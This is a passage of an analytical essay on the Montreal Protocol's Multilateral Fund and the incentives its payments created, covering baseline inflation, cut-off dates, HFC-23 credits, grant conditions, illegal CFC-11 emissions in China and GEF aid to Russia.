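The two countries had the leverage to ask for this because, by one estimate at the time, they would consume a third of the world's CFCs by 2008. The treaty's ban on trade with non-members put little pressure on countries that could make the chemicals themselves. DeSombre points out that the ban might even have backfired, because producers outside the treaty could have supplied other non-members and formed a trading bloc. By the time of the negotiations, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users among developing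 countries that had joined.

The extra $80 million was the price of the two countries' participation. This was hold-up rather than moral hazard, because neither had yet accepted an obligation it could shirk.

DeSombre feared the same thing would happen again after these countries joined. As industrialised countries closed their plants, the remaining producers would control more of the world's output and could demand more for giving it up. She saw signs of this in 1999, when developing countries pressed for a larger replenishment and Malaysia said it would have to delay its planned CFC phase-out until more funding was available. Malaysia's announcement is ambiguous, because a country that really lacked the money would have said the same.

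The size of the replenishments, though only a rough test, doesn't support her fear for that round. Donors agreed on $440 million for 2000–2002, the period the countries were bargaining over, down from $466 million for 1997–1999. The figure rose to $573 million for 2003–2005, but by then recipients faced real cuts and would have needed more money even if they had bargained less hard.

### Growth before the freeze

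There is better evidence for the accusation about growth. DeSombre writes that the major producers increased their consumption throughout the period before the freeze, which also raised their baselines. By 1999 China accounted for 90 per cent of the world's halon production.

That last figure overstates the growth, because when industrialised countries stop producing a chemical, other countries' share rises even if their output stays the same. But developing countries' output also rose. Seidel and colleagues show CFC production moving to Article 5 parties and attribute this partly to the grace period, which allowed use to grow there while it fell elsewhere. For China, they also mention cheap raw materials, low energy prices and skilled chemical producers. Some of the growth may have come from companies based in industrialised countries that set up joint ventures in developing countries to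 keep making CFCs.

It is hard to say how much of this growth the Fund caused. A country would have bought more CFCs in 1996 whether it was getting richer, inflating its baseline or expecting a free conversion. A jump in the three baseline years followed by a fall would suggest that countries were inflating their baselines, but DeSombre describes a general rise over the decade, which fits all three explanations.

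The sums that producers later received show why the prospect of payment could matter. The Committee approved $150 million to end China's 45,000 tonnes of CFC production and $82 million to end about 22,000 tonnes in India. These sums equal roughly $3.30 and $3.70 per kilogram of output, compared with a CFC price of about $1.50 per kilogram in the 1980s. If extra output had earned the same rate, an additional 1,000 tonnes in China would have brought in about $3.3 million. The payment for an extra tonne was probably lower, because the Committee based the sums on lost profits. It also considered how much of its capacity each plant had historically used, so an owner could not count on being paid for an idle plant built to be closed.

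The clearest case of a country exploiting the rules came in 1996, when China asked for money to convert one halon plant while building others to increase its output. DeSombre calls this within the letter of the law but contrary to its spirit. China hid little of this, so it was not moral hazard in the strict sense. China had noticed that the Fund assessed each plant separately, although the effect on the ozone layer depends on the total. The Committee later disallowed such funding and required a country to show that its overall consumption of a substance was falling before it could receive money to close or convert a production plant.

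A few countries instead had an incentive to report low consumption. A country lost its Article 5 status, and so its access to the Fund, if it used 0.3 kilograms or more per person. Kuwait and Lebanon both reported figures above the limit and later submitted corrected data that put them below it. The corrections benefited both countries but were not necessarily dishonest. In a country of 2 million people the limit is 600 tonnes, so if customs officers recorded a single shipment as an import and missed its re-export, the error could put the reported total over the limit.

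Early data were poor in many countries, and much of the information on consumption was still missing in the mid-1990s. In 1994 the parties threatened to withdraw Article 5 treatment from countries that did not report a baseline within a year after the Committee accepted their national programme. Judging a particular correction requires comparing it with trade records or suppliers' sales.

### Cut-off dates and starting points

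A funded conversion does not help the ozone layer if consumption grows by the same amount elsewhere in the country. Suppose the Fund pays a foam factory to stop using 100 tonnes of CFCs a year, and a new factory opens that uses 100 tonnes. The project has met its target, but national consumption has not changed, and the new factory may later apply for a grant too.

By 1995 the Fund was paying for sector strategies, plans intended to show how a country's projects fitted together and to prevent this kind of offset. According to UNEP's 1995 report, the Committee also decided that year, because of technological advances, not to consider converting any capacity installed after 28 July. DeSombre dates the rule to August. Anyone who built a CFC line after the cut-off had to expect to pay for its conversion.

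The cut-off made new capacity ineligible for grants but did not prohibit it. A country could still ask the Fund to convert its old plants while its firms built new ones at their own expense, so the Committee also needed a rule on total consumption. China made its halon request the year after the cut-off.

How well a cut-off works also depends on when firms learn of it. The Committee adopted the 1995 cut-off at about the time it took effect, so firms could not rush to build beforehand. For HCFCs, the Committee decided in 2010 to use 21 September 2007, the date when the parties agreed to speed up the phase-out. Backdating the cut-off left firms no time to rush, though it was harsh on a firm that had built in good faith in 2008. For HFCs, the cut-off is 1 January 2020 for countries whose baseline years are 2020–2022 and 1 January 2024 for those whose baseline years are 2024–2026. The parties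 set both dates in 2016, in the decision that accompanied the Kigali Amendment. A firm planning a new HFC line in 2017 therefore knew that the line would qualify for a grant if it was ready within three years.

The HFC cut-off dates fall on the first day of the baseline years. A manufacturing line that opens in 2021 therefore raises its country's baseline, and so the amount the country may later consume, but it does not qualify for conversion money, as it might have under a later cut-off date.

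A cut-off also deters only those who believe it will last. The Fund's agreement to pay for closing India's CFC production ruled out further money for any of those facilities that switched to making HCFCs, even if the parties later changed the Protocol. Seidel and colleagues trace this to a policy of not paying for double conversions, from CFCs to HCFCs and then from HCFCs to something else. But in 2007 the parties, wanting a faster end to HCFCs, instructed the Committee to change its rules on second conversions and on facilities built after 1995. Eight years later the Committee still could not agree on whether to pay HCFC plants that it had already paid to stop making CFCs. Meanwhile it approved $385 million, spread over 17 years, to end HCFC production in China.

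The Fund can end up paying twice even when recipients have not exploited it. In the early 1990s HCFCs and HFCs were often the best replacements available, and countries had not yet agreed to control HFCs. China spent $17 million of its CFC closure money on a plant to make HFC-134a. The Kigali Amendment now covers that chemical, so the Fund may later pay to reduce production it helped to build. By 1995 the Committee could at least foresee the problem with HCFCs, and it told the agencies to presume against using them. Proposals to use them in insulating foam for household refrigerators had to include a justification and an estimate of the cost of the second conversion. When comparing projects, the Committee also discounted the cost of those that used hydrocarbons by 35 per cent, which made this longer-lasting option easier to approve.

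In 2001 the Committee went beyond judging individual plants and set a limit on how much consumption it would pay to eliminate in each country. Kelly describes this as a stocktaking in which the Committee established what countries were then consuming, reset the amounts eligible for funding, and deducted each later approval from the total. For example, a country with a starting point of 1,000 tonnes that receives grants to eliminate 300 can claim for another 700. If new factories then add 200 tonnes, the country must eliminate the extra 200 at its own expense.

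A starting point limits funding for growth at old plants as well as new ones, which a cut-off date cannot do. But it applies only from the day it is set, so any consumption a country added before then may increase the amount it can claim for. It can also penalise countries that cut consumption early. If the Fund bases the starting point on current consumption, a country that has already cut 200 tonnes without a grant can claim for 200 fewer tonnes.

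For HFCs, the Committee will measure the starting point in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which gives more weight to gases that cause more warming. But according to UNEP's 2025 report, the Committee will not consider the level of the starting point until its last meeting of 2029. Until then, countries can't be sure which growth they will have to handle without the Fund's help. The Committee has already made an exception for HFCs that cause less warming and are brought in by funded conversions. The Fund can later pay to replace these gases too if a country needs this to meet its final target, even if the country has used up its eligible total.

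The smallest users have no starting point if they use HFCs only for servicing equipment. Their grants rise in steps, some of them large, according to average use in the baseline years. A country that averaged 199 tonnes gets $190,000 towards its first 10 per cent cut, while one that averaged 200 tonnes gets $325,000. Raising a three-year average by one tonne takes three more tonnes of gas, which would cost about $21,000 at the 2015 price of HFC-134a and add $135,000 to the grant. The Committee adopted the scale in 2023, after the 2020–2022 baseline years had ended, so countries with those baseline years could raise their averages only by revising their data. A scale that rose smoothly would have avoided the problem.

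### Credits for destroying HFC-23

The best-documented case of a payment that increased the harm it was meant to reduce comes from the Clean Development Mechanism of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Projects that cut emissions in developing countries earned credits, which industrialised countries could buy and count towards their own targets. The mechanism was a carbon market rather than a compliance assistance fund, because developing countries had no emission limits under Kyoto that the payments could help them meet.

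HFC-23 is a waste gas from making HCFC-22, a common refrigerant. The Clean Development Mechanism counted a tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Wara (2007), in *Is the global carbon market working?*, estimated that credits from HFC-23 projects would be worth about €4.7 billion up to 2012, while the equipment to capture and destroy the gas would probably cost less than €100 million. He calculated that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant.

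The rules allowed credits for HFC-23 waste of up to 3 per cent of HCFC-22 output. At that rate, making a tonne of HCFC-22 also produced 30 kilograms of HFC-23, worth 351 credits. At an illustrative price of €10 per credit, that waste would have brought in €3,510. A plant that let its waste rate fall from 3 to 2 per cent would have lost a third of that income.

The designers of the scheme had foreseen some of the danger, so they admitted only plants with an operating history in the early 2000s and capped the production that could earn credits. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, used the projects' monitoring data to show that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it than when they could. The rules of the mechanism also appeared to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made. The evidence is persuasive because it compares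 the same plants with and without payment. The finding also means that some of the credited reductions were probably not real. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in its carbon market from May 2013.

The Fund could also encourage harmful production, but it pays agreed costs, whereas the carbon market paid a price unrelated to cost. A firm that receives exactly the cost of its conversion gains nothing by building a factory just to convert it, although the promise of a free conversion may make it more willing to build a factory it already wanted. The incentive is as strong as it was for HFC-23 only when the payment far exceeds the cost. The Fund may now pay for destroying HFC-23 too, since the Kigali Amendment requires parties to limit HFC-23 emissions and the relevant guideline covers the costs of reducing them.

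### What Article 5 countries achieved

Despite these worries, the use of ozone-depleting chemicals fell substantially. By November 1995, Fund projects had eliminated 7,500 tonnes, weighted by how much damage each chemical does to the ozone layer. DeSombre's figures imply that the total had reached roughly 40,000 tonnes of consumption by early 1999. Kelly puts the total from projects approved through 2002 at about 128,000 tonnes of consumption and 52,000 tonnes of production. The largest producers also finished before the 2010 deadline. China closed nearly all of its CFC production in mid-2007 and India stopped in August 2008, although scientists later traced illegal emissions of one CFC partly to eastern China.

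These figures would be surprising if most recipients had been stalling for more money. The early closures would be especially surprising, because China and India had the strongest bargaining position and the most to gain from holding out. Both were being paid to close, however, so although their record shows that countries will act early under a funded agreement, it is not evidence of what they would have done without one.

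The eliminated tonnage counts only what projects removed, so it does not fall when a new factory opens elsewhere. National consumption is a better measure, but a country whose consumption grew quickly before the freeze could comply while using more than it had in 1990. Eliminated tonnage rose sharply after 1999, perhaps because countries waited until the limits applied to them, or perhaps because projects approved in the mid-1990s took that long to finish.

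Isolating the Fund's effect requires similar countries that had no access to it, and almost none exist. Nearly every developing country joined the treaty and qualified. The economies in transition did not qualify, but they had earlier deadlines and collapsing industries. Comparing countries just above and just below the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person would be better, but few countries were just above it, and some, like Kuwait and Lebanon, crossed the limit when they corrected their data.

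Comparing factories built shortly before and shortly after the July 1995 cut-off may be a better way to test whether the Fund encouraged delay. Only the older factories could apply for a conversion grant, but both groups faced the same national deadlines and prices. If the ineligible factories gave up CFCs sooner, the prospect of a grant was probably holding the eligible ones back. If the ineligible factories took longer, the grants were speeding conversion, even if some firms waited for them.

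## Conditions on the Multilateral Fund's money

Donors attach conditions to aid to restore the effort that a promise of money can weaken. A condition also tells a government what it has to prove, and proving something can be easier than doing it. There are four kinds of condition:

- An eligibility condition admits a party because of what it is, for example a developing country that uses little of a chemical.
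- A policy condition pays for a promise or a rule, such as a law that requires a licence for imports.
- A results condition pays once somebody has checked an outcome, such as a fall in imports.
- A reverse condition makes the obligation itself wait until aid arrives.

The Fund's main eligibility condition is a limit of 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person, which gives a country near the limit a reason to dispute its figures. Victor (1996) reports in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* that Kuwait and Lebanon both corrected their figures to get back under the limit. Kuwait blamed a typographical error in its halon data, and Lebanon disputed the population statistics. The Implementation Committee advised that the Secretariat had to use a country's own population figure when it conflicted with the United Nations estimate.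 A country could therefore become eligible again without giving up any chemicals. But Cyprus and Slovenia, which were also over the limit in 1995, planned to comply without Article 5 status. Both wanted to join the European Union, none of whose members counted as a developing country.

The Fund also sets policy conditions. Before the Fund approves a plan to phase out HCFCs, the government must confirm that it has an enforceable system of import licences and quotas. A government can meet this condition with a law it barely applies, because the Fund cannot easily check from Montreal. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA 2025), a campaign group, points out that the Protocol requires parties to report only that they have set up a licensing system, and that nobody independently verifies whether the system meets the treaty's requirements. EIA wants stricter rules, but its figures come from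 the Ozone Secretariat's own review of 100 licensing systems. Only 70 explicitly required export licences, although the Protocol makes them mandatory, and only 29 issued a licence for each shipment.

### When the obligation waits for the aid

Developing countries obtained a reverse condition in the London negotiations of 1990. Paragraph 5 of Article 5 states that their capacity to meet the controls, and their implementation of them, "will depend upon" effective financial cooperation and technology transfer. Under paragraph 6, an Article 5 party that has taken "all practicable steps" but still cannot comply because this support was inadequate may notify the Secretariat at any time. The parties then decide what to do at their next meeting. Paragraph 7 bars the use of the noncompliance procedure against the country until that meeting, or for longer if the parties agree there.

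How far this weakens the obligation is debatable. "Will depend upon" can be read as a legal condition or as a prediction that poor countries won't manage without help. Paragraph 6 supports reading it as a prediction, because a country that gives notice still has its duty to comply, and the other parties decide what follows. But since the parties meet annually, a country can avoid a noncompliance case for up to a year by sending one letter of notice.

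The reverse condition gives a party an incentive to blame the donors. In the mid-1990s such blame would often have been justified, because the Fund was short of money and its agencies were slow. But the other parties would have to judge whether the government had taken all practicable steps, which brings back the problem of hidden effort.

Even so, recipients had good reason to want this protection. Victor explains that the parties deliberately left the legal status of contributions vague. Most donors regarded them as binding, while the United States considered them voluntary, and no donor wanted to raise the issue formally for fear that the agreement would unravel. Paying into the Fund was the only significant commitment under the Protocol that had never been on the Implementation Committee's agenda. Without a reverse condition, developing countries would have had firm duties that depended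 in practice on payments nobody would enforce.

The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, applies the same idea through a timetable. It obliges members to simplify customs procedures, for example by letting traders file documents before their goods arrive. Each developing country decides for itself which duties it can carry out from the start (Category A), which need only more time (Category B), and which need both time and assistance (Category C). For each Category C duty, it gives an indicative date and describes the help it needs. It then reports what it has arranged with donors before committing to a definitive date. The least developed countries follow similar steps with longer deadlines.

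A country that is going to miss its deadline can ask for an extension. The first extension is automatic if the country requests no more than 18 months, or three years for a least developed country. If the country still lacks the capacity after that, five independent experts examine its claim. The agreement does not require the country to carry out the duty until it has acquired the capacity.

Category C gives a country an incentive to list too many duties and propose late dates, because nobody has to approve the list. The incentive is probably modest in customs reform, since a country's own traders gain when goods clear the port faster. It would be stronger in an ozone treaty, where most of the benefit of a country's cuts goes to other countries. Category C does have an advantage over Article 5, because a country must normally say which duties it needs help with before it fails to perform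 them. Under Article 5, the treaty sets the dates and a country can give its excuse after missing them.

### Mauritania and the 1994 rule

The Fund could not reward reductions until it knew what countries were using. By 1994, 51 developing countries had missed the deadline for supplying their baseline data. The Implementation Committee began by inviting the nine worst offenders to explain themselves at a meeting in 1993. Six came, and five parties brought their data or sent it shortly before. The committee invited seven parties the next year. Five came, and three of those reported that they had just submitted their data.

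In 1994 the parties added a rule that a country could lose Article 5 treatment, and with it access to the Fund, if it did not report its data within a year of having an approved country programme and projects to strengthen its institutions. Donors had pressed for the rule, while some developing-country members of the Implementation Committee worried that strict terms would ignore how hard the data were to gather. But a country programme usually included money for collecting the data, and outside consultants often did the work. The Fund thus paid for the capacity to report before a country could be penalised for not reporting, and it would have to do the same with an understaffed inspectorate.

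Mauritania persistently failed to report its data. The Implementation Committee recommended withdrawing its Article 5 status, and the parties were about to vote on doing so. Within days, Mauritania submitted the data. Victor treats this as evidence that the threat worked, and the timing makes that hard to doubt. But it was an easy case, because Mauritania could keep its grants and its extra ten years to comply just by submitting the data.

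The Protocol let parties report estimates, and by the end of 1995 neither the Committee nor any party had formally challenged the accuracy of any party's data. The 1994 rule therefore rewarded a country for submitting a baseline, whether or not it was accurate.

The 1994 rule applied to baseline data but not to annual data, so comparing the two gives a rough indication of its effect. By 1995 every developing country with a long-standing country programme had supplied its baseline, but about half of all parties had not reported their annual data for 1993. The comparison may overstate the effect of threatening to withhold grants, since a country reports a baseline once and annual data every year. Several industrialised countries, which had no grants to lose, were also late with their annual data.

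On this evidence, Victor argues for closer links between the Fund and the Implementation Committee. The two exchanged information, but the Fund's representatives had never referred a case of noncompliance to the Committee. He suggests this was because they were concerned mainly with paying out money and tended to share the recipients' view. As a next step, he proposes also making grants depend on annual data, with a grace period of up to two or three years.

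He also argues that the Fund should use such threats sparingly. Developing countries joined mainly because of the grants and the ban on trade with outsiders. If the parties cut off the grants too readily, a critical group of countries might produce and use the chemicals outside the treaty. He adds that the threat is useless against countries that receive no grants, and too blunt for a government that is trying in good faith but has met unforeseen problems. Strict conditions might also cause the distrust and evasion that he associates with International Monetary Fund lending.

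The danger of driving a party out varies greatly by country. Mauritania could hardly have built its own CFC industry, so its departure would have done the other parties little harm. China or India could have done far more damage by leaving. The threat to stop funding is therefore most credible against the countries whose compliance matters least to the ozone layer. For large producers, the Fund needed a penalty it could apply in smaller amounts.

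### Paying one year at a time

The Fund's Executive Committee wrote conditions into its own agreements with governments, although Victor had expected the Implementation Committee to become the arbiter once developing countries faced real limits. Under a multi-year agreement, the Executive Committee and the government fix a total grant in advance, divide it into tranches and set a maximum level of consumption or production for each year. This moves the condition from single factories to the national total.

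The Committee's standard agreement sets several conditions for the next tranche. The country must have met its targets for all the relevant years, and an independent party must have confirmed this unless the Committee waives verification. The country must also report on its work so far and submit a plan for the next period. Finally, it must have made significant progress on the activities it has started and spent more than 20 per cent of the previous tranche, so that unused money doesn't accumulate.

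China's 1999 agreement to end its CFC production applied this approach on a large scale. It limited output to about 45,000 tonnes in 1999, 40,000 tonnes in 2000 and 30,000 tonnes in 2003, and required production to end by 2010. The Fund granted $150 million, with $20 million due in the first year and $13 million in each of the next ten. The World Bank had auditors check production at the plants. After the 2003 instalment, the Fund could still withhold $78 million, but after the 2009 instalment it had nothing left to withhold under this agreement.

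A country that misses a target loses its right to receive the next tranche on schedule. The Committee can restore the funding on a revised schedule once the country has met its overdue obligations, and it may also reduce the grant for each unit by which the country exceeded its limit. Many agreements with small users of HCFCs set the reduction at $180 per kilogram, weighted by damage to the ozone layer. HCFC-22 has a weight of 0.055, so a country that exceeds its limit by two tonnes of this gas is 110 weighted kilograms over and could lose $19,800.

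Later agreements cap the reduction at the size of the tranche the country is requesting. If that tranche is $50,000, the country reaches the cap at about five tonnes of excess HCFC-22, and further imports that year do not increase the penalty. The cap protects a poor country from a ruinous penalty, but the clause therefore deters small breaches better than large ones. The penalty also falls on the government's programme, while the trader who imported the extra gas keeps the profit. The government has to deter the trader itself, by fining him or withdrawing his licence.

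It is unclear how often the Committee has reduced a grant in this way. Under the standard clause, it "may" do so, but it can also respond more mildly by holding back a tranche until the country returns to its target. A tranche can also be late because a report was missing or the country had spent too little of the last one, so delays alone don't show that the Committee penalises excess consumption. The requirement to verify before paying is probably the stronger part of the agreement, because it makes withholding the default. Members have to agree to punish a particular government before they can reduce the total, and half of them represent other recipients.

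### Targets that are too easy

A results condition gives a government an incentive to seek an easy target, and many of the current HFC plans have one. Targets are easy partly because each country's HFC baseline includes an allowance for HCFCs equal to 65 per cent of its old HCFC baseline. EIA (2025) reports that only 12 of the 73 plans approved by late 2025 set a 2029 target below the country's average HFC use in 2020–2022. Under its proposed target, Ethiopia could use 56 per cent more HFCs in 2029 than it reported for 2024 and still pass verification.

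Some growth is reasonable, because countries still have to replace their remaining HCFCs and many people are buying their first air conditioner. But the allowance looks too generous on average. In the baseline years, these countries were using about 41 per cent of their HCFC baseline, while the formula adds 65 per cent. Verification can't correct this, because the verifier checks whether consumption met the agreed target, not whether meeting it required any effort.

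Easy targets do not guarantee compliance either. EIA counts 14 countries that reported HFC use above their baselines, and eight of them already had an approved plan. Exceeding the baseline is not always a breach, because some countries' limits do not begin until 2028.

The reported data also need checking when a country meets its limit. For most developing countries, the limit in 2024 was equal to the baseline. In EIA's table, Botswana, Eritrea and Angola all reported use that year within 0.05 per cent of their baselines. Angola's figure was 19 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent below its limit of 3,878,000 tonnes. A government could honestly report a figure this close to its limit if it issued import quotas up to the limit and traders used all of them, but it could also get there by reporting the quotas instead of the imports. A verifier would need customs entries and suppliers' invoices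 to tell which had happened.

The Committee can at least stop a country from gaining a larger allowance by revising its data. Somalia asked to correct its figure for 2022, which would raise its baseline by about 16 per cent. It agreed to keep its 2029 target unchanged if the parties accepted the correction. That target would then be 22 per cent below the new baseline instead of 10 per cent. The same undertaking would suit any country that revises its data after negotiating a grant, because the country could still correct a genuine error.

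### Helping a party already in breach

More Article 5 parties came before the Implementation Committee once their own limits took effect. According to a United Nations handbook on the ozone treaties, the Committee had considered several such parties, and the meetings from 2000 to 2002 tested the compliance procedures again. The Committee usually agrees a plan of action with the party, setting annual limits that return the country to compliance over several years. The plan often includes promises to enforce quotas or ban imports of certain equipment.

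The Meeting of the Parties then adopts the plan in a decision with fairly standard wording. As long as the country keeps to the plan, the other parties treat it like "a Party in good standing" and it continues to receive assistance. The decision also includes a warning that the parties may consider stronger measures if the country falls behind. Exporting countries could, for instance, stop supplying the chemical concerned. This is useful when poor border control is part of the problem, because it doesn't depend on the country's own customs service.

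Aid under a plan of action is remedial, and whether it also rewards noncompliance depends on what the party would have received by complying. A party that gets only the grants it was already due, late or reduced, would still have done better by complying. If the Fund adds a project that only noncompliant parties can obtain, the advantage of complying shrinks, as in the earlier example of a rescue payment.

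Extra time to comply can be a reward even when the grant stays the same. For example, a country with a limit of 100 tonnes a year might use 130. Its plan of action then allows 120 tonnes the next year and 110 the year after, before it returns to 100. Including the year of the breach, the country has used 60 tonnes more than the treaty allowed, and its firms have had three extra years to adjust. If other governments could count on the same terms, some might prefer to exceed the limit and negotiate. The parties can reduce this incentive by requiring the country to make up its excess with deeper cuts later, or by allowing such terms only once.

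Donors have good reasons to keep paying despite this risk. If they stopped the grant, the country might lose the officials who license imports and compile its data. Its consumption could then rise further, and the other parties would know less about it. A plan of action also gives donors new deadlines at which they can withhold money. But the plan motivates the government only if donors are prepared to stop paying when the government breaks that plan as well.

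### CFC-11 after the last payment

Scientists discovered the Fund's hardest case through atmospheric measurements. The concentration of CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam, had been falling steadily since 2002. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. This implied that annual global emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, although countries were reporting almost no production. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not readily explain the increase.

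In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced part of the rise to eastern China, using stations in South Korea and Japan that sample air from the Asian mainland. They estimated that the region's emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher (plus or minus 3,000) in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly because of increases around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, and they could not locate the rest from the stations' data. Production may have been considerably larger than these emissions, because most of the gas stays inside the foam for years.

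EIA (2021) says its investigations exposed massive illegal use of CFC-11 in China's foam industry. A likely motive was cost, since CFC-11 worked well in foam and the legal alternatives were more expensive or faced tightening controls. Emissions had risen by roughly 7,000 tonnes a year. At the rate it paid to end China's CFC production, the Fund had spent about $23 million to eliminate that amount.

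The earlier audits may still have been accurate. Auditors can visit a registered plant, check its records and confirm that its owners have dismantled the equipment, but they can't visit a plant that nobody has declared. The agreement paid for closing known producers, while keeping new ones from appearing was a task for China's police and environmental inspectors long after the grant ended. The emissions show that illegal producers operated for several years without the authorities stopping them, but not that the central government tolerated the trade.

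The CFC agreements let the Fund withhold a tranche or reduce the remaining grant, but this gave it little leverage when emissions began to rise, because it had already paid the last instalments. China was still receiving money to phase out HCFCs, and donors could in principle have delayed that instead. But the annual targets for that money covered HCFCs, so a country could meet them while illegal workshops made CFC-11. Withholding the money would also have endangered the HCFC phase-out, which the donors wanted.

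The Executive Committee chose to examine China's controls. It told the parties, in a statement published by the Ozone Secretariat, that it had discussed the emissions extensively at its 83rd meeting in 2019, drawing on reports about China's systems for monitoring, verification and enforcement. It welcomed regulatory steps and looked for ways to strengthen the procedures countries use to report to the Fund. The parties also wanted technical advice, and the Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel produced a task force report on the emissions in September 2019 (TEAP, 2019).

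Global emissions then fell quickly, with later measurements showing a drop of about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019 and a large decline in eastern China. Public exposure and Chinese enforcement are the most likely causes, since the fall began within about a year of the first scientific report. China may also have worried about its future grants, but the timing does not distinguish the effect of that concern from the effect of embarrassment. By 2021 EIA acknowledged that emissions were falling again, but noted that their exact scale and the amount of CFC-11 still stored in foam and equipment were unknown.

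### What the parties have changed since

The CFC-11 case exposed gaps in what the Fund can do after its last payment and in what anyone can detect without air measurements. The parties have done more about detection. EIA traces the discussions from a 2019 paper by the Secretariat on illegal production and trade, through a workshop in 2023, to a long list of possible reforms. The decisions that followed mostly concerned sharing information on illegal trade and filling gaps in the network of monitoring stations. The parties did not create independent checks on licensing systems.

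In a 2025 decision published by the Ozone Secretariat, the parties to the Montreal Protocol asked the Fund to consider the costs of monitoring stations when designing a way to pay for pilot projects. In response, the Executive Committee set aside $9.25 million in July 2026 for three pilot projects on regional monitoring and made the World Meteorological Organization one of the Fund's implementing agencies, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). The committee also approved $1.8 million to keep three stations running.

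Air measurements usefully supplement the Fund's audits because they can reveal production that no government has reported. They are much less suitable for deciding on a particular tranche. The CFC-11 estimate for eastern China, for example, had an uncertainty of more than 40 per cent, and scientists published it years after the emissions began. The Fund would do better to treat an unexpected reading as a reason to inspect, and to hold back part of the grant until the inspectors have reported.

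The Fund would also need to hold back some money until after the phase-out is complete. If it had kept 10 per cent of China's $150 million and released it in equal parts over the ten years after 2010, it could have withheld $1.5 million each year. That is a small sum for China, but it might have paid for regular inspections of foam factories. However, a country needs the money while it is closing its plants, and would probably ask for a larger total to make up for the wait.

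Stations also need host governments, which may hesitate to accept an instrument whose data could incriminate their own industry. At the November 2026 meeting in Kigali, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties discussed data-sharing and liability but could not agree on matters such as operating arrangements for host countries. They adopted no decision on expanding the network. They did encourage countries to voluntarily share atmospheric data on HFC-23, whose measured emissions exceed reported ones, and asked for more scientific analysis.

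The wider reforms have moved even more slowly. Talks on strengthening the Protocol's institutions ended without a result in November 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025) and again in Kigali a year later. The proposals in Kigali concerned licensing, data reporting and illegal trade, and the parties could not agree even on additional voluntary tools. They will resume the talks in 2027.

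## How the Global Environment Facility made aid to Russia conditional

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) was freer to set conditions than the Multilateral Fund, which had to negotiate them in a committee where recipients held half the seats. The GEF had this freedom because the Protocol gave former Soviet and Eastern European states no right to aid. Russia was its largest case. In 1995 the Russian government told the other parties that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC use and asked them for help. The parties had to decide how much of Russia's account to believe.

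### Russia's three requests

In *Compliance and Transition*, Werksman (1996) follows the case from Russia's first warning in October 1994. By May 1995 the government had notified the parties that it could not meet the 1 January 1996 deadline. It asked for up to five more years, no new limits on its exports, and financial and technical help. The Implementation Committee treated this as a self-report of noncompliance, although Russia had not called it one.

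Russia had a strong case that it was unable to comply. Its economy had collapsed, and it had inherited the industry that made 110,000 of the 125,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances the Soviet Union produced in 1990. By some estimates its income per person was below that of Brazil, which could draw on the Multilateral Fund. Russia was supposed to pay into the Fund and owed it more than $54 million. The government complained that Russia was "now poorer than many of those whom [it] is required to help".

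Other facts also suggested that Russia was bargaining. It argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the Protocol, and that the Soviet collapse was *force majeure*, an event beyond a state's control that excuses it from meeting its obligations. But Russia itself ratified the 1990 London Amendment within a month of the Soviet Union's dissolution. Because the government did not try to leave the treaty, Werksman concludes that it used these arguments to win sympathy and make the other parties uneasy. Russia was also lobbying to join the OECD, an organisation of richer countries, while seeking the treatment given to poorer ones.

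Russia's past compliance did not help the parties decide. It had met its targets through 1995, but the government admitted that the slump in production, not its policies, was the reason, so the record contained no evidence of effort. If industry recovered, Russia would have to hold back output, import expensive substitutes or break the Protocol. It could comply, but at a high economic cost, and the Protocol did not specify how high that cost must be before a state can plead incapacity.

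### Three tranches

Under the GEF's ozone strategy, a country was eligible for funding only if it had joined the Protocol and the London Amendment. If its case was before the Implementation Committee, it also needed the endorsement of that committee and the Ozone Secretariat. According to Victor, the GEF funded a country only if the committee approved its plan for returning to compliance.

Russia had already met the first condition by ratifying the London Amendment in 1992. The GEF did not require it to accept the Copenhagen Amendment, which controlled additional chemicals. Russia accepted that amendment only in 2005, according to the GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2009).

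Werksman describes how the GEF divided its Russian projects into three tranches, each with its own conditions. In the first, the GEF granted $8.6 million and the recipient firm added $5.6 million to replace CFCs in spray cans with hydrocarbons. This would cut Russia's CFC consumption by 10.5 per cent of its 1992 level. The GEF's governing council included the project in its programme in 1995, before the parties met in December. In return, Russia was to present to that meeting a national phase-out programme and its plans for dealing with its contributions to the Multilateral Fund.

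The council then suspended new ozone projects while it reconsidered which countries should qualify. Before approving the second tranche in 1996, it asked for the Implementation Committee's opinion. The committee favoured faster help for projects already proposed but wanted help for later ones to depend on Russia providing more information. The council approved the tranche on condition that the Ozone Secretariat first confirmed that Russia had answered the committee's questions satisfactorily.

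The default was therefore to withhold payment, as in the Multilateral Fund's later multi-year agreements. The arrangement also let people who knew the treaty judge compliance, while those who controlled the money decided whether to pay.

The promise of money probably helped to produce a plan. By August 1995 the Implementation Committee had received a government decree and a message from the head of the government, and it found them insufficient. UNEP's *Decision X/26*, which the parties adopted in 1998, records that Russia submitted a fuller programme in October 1995 and revised it in November. The programme contained a phase-out schedule and benchmarks. Russia submitted it after the GEF had made such a programme a condition of aid, and shortly before the December meeting. The meeting would have put pressure on Russia even without the grant, so the timing does not prove that the grant was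 the cause.

Russia's data took longer to obtain, and in March 1996 the committee was still asking for production and consumption figures for the baseline year, 1986, and for later years. Some of the difficulty was genuine, because the old Soviet figures covered territory that now belonged to other states, several of which had not joined the Protocol. A working group of the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel helped by quietly visiting countries to collect data. By 1998 the parties could compare Russia's output with its benchmarks, but they were still asking for a complete copy of the programme.

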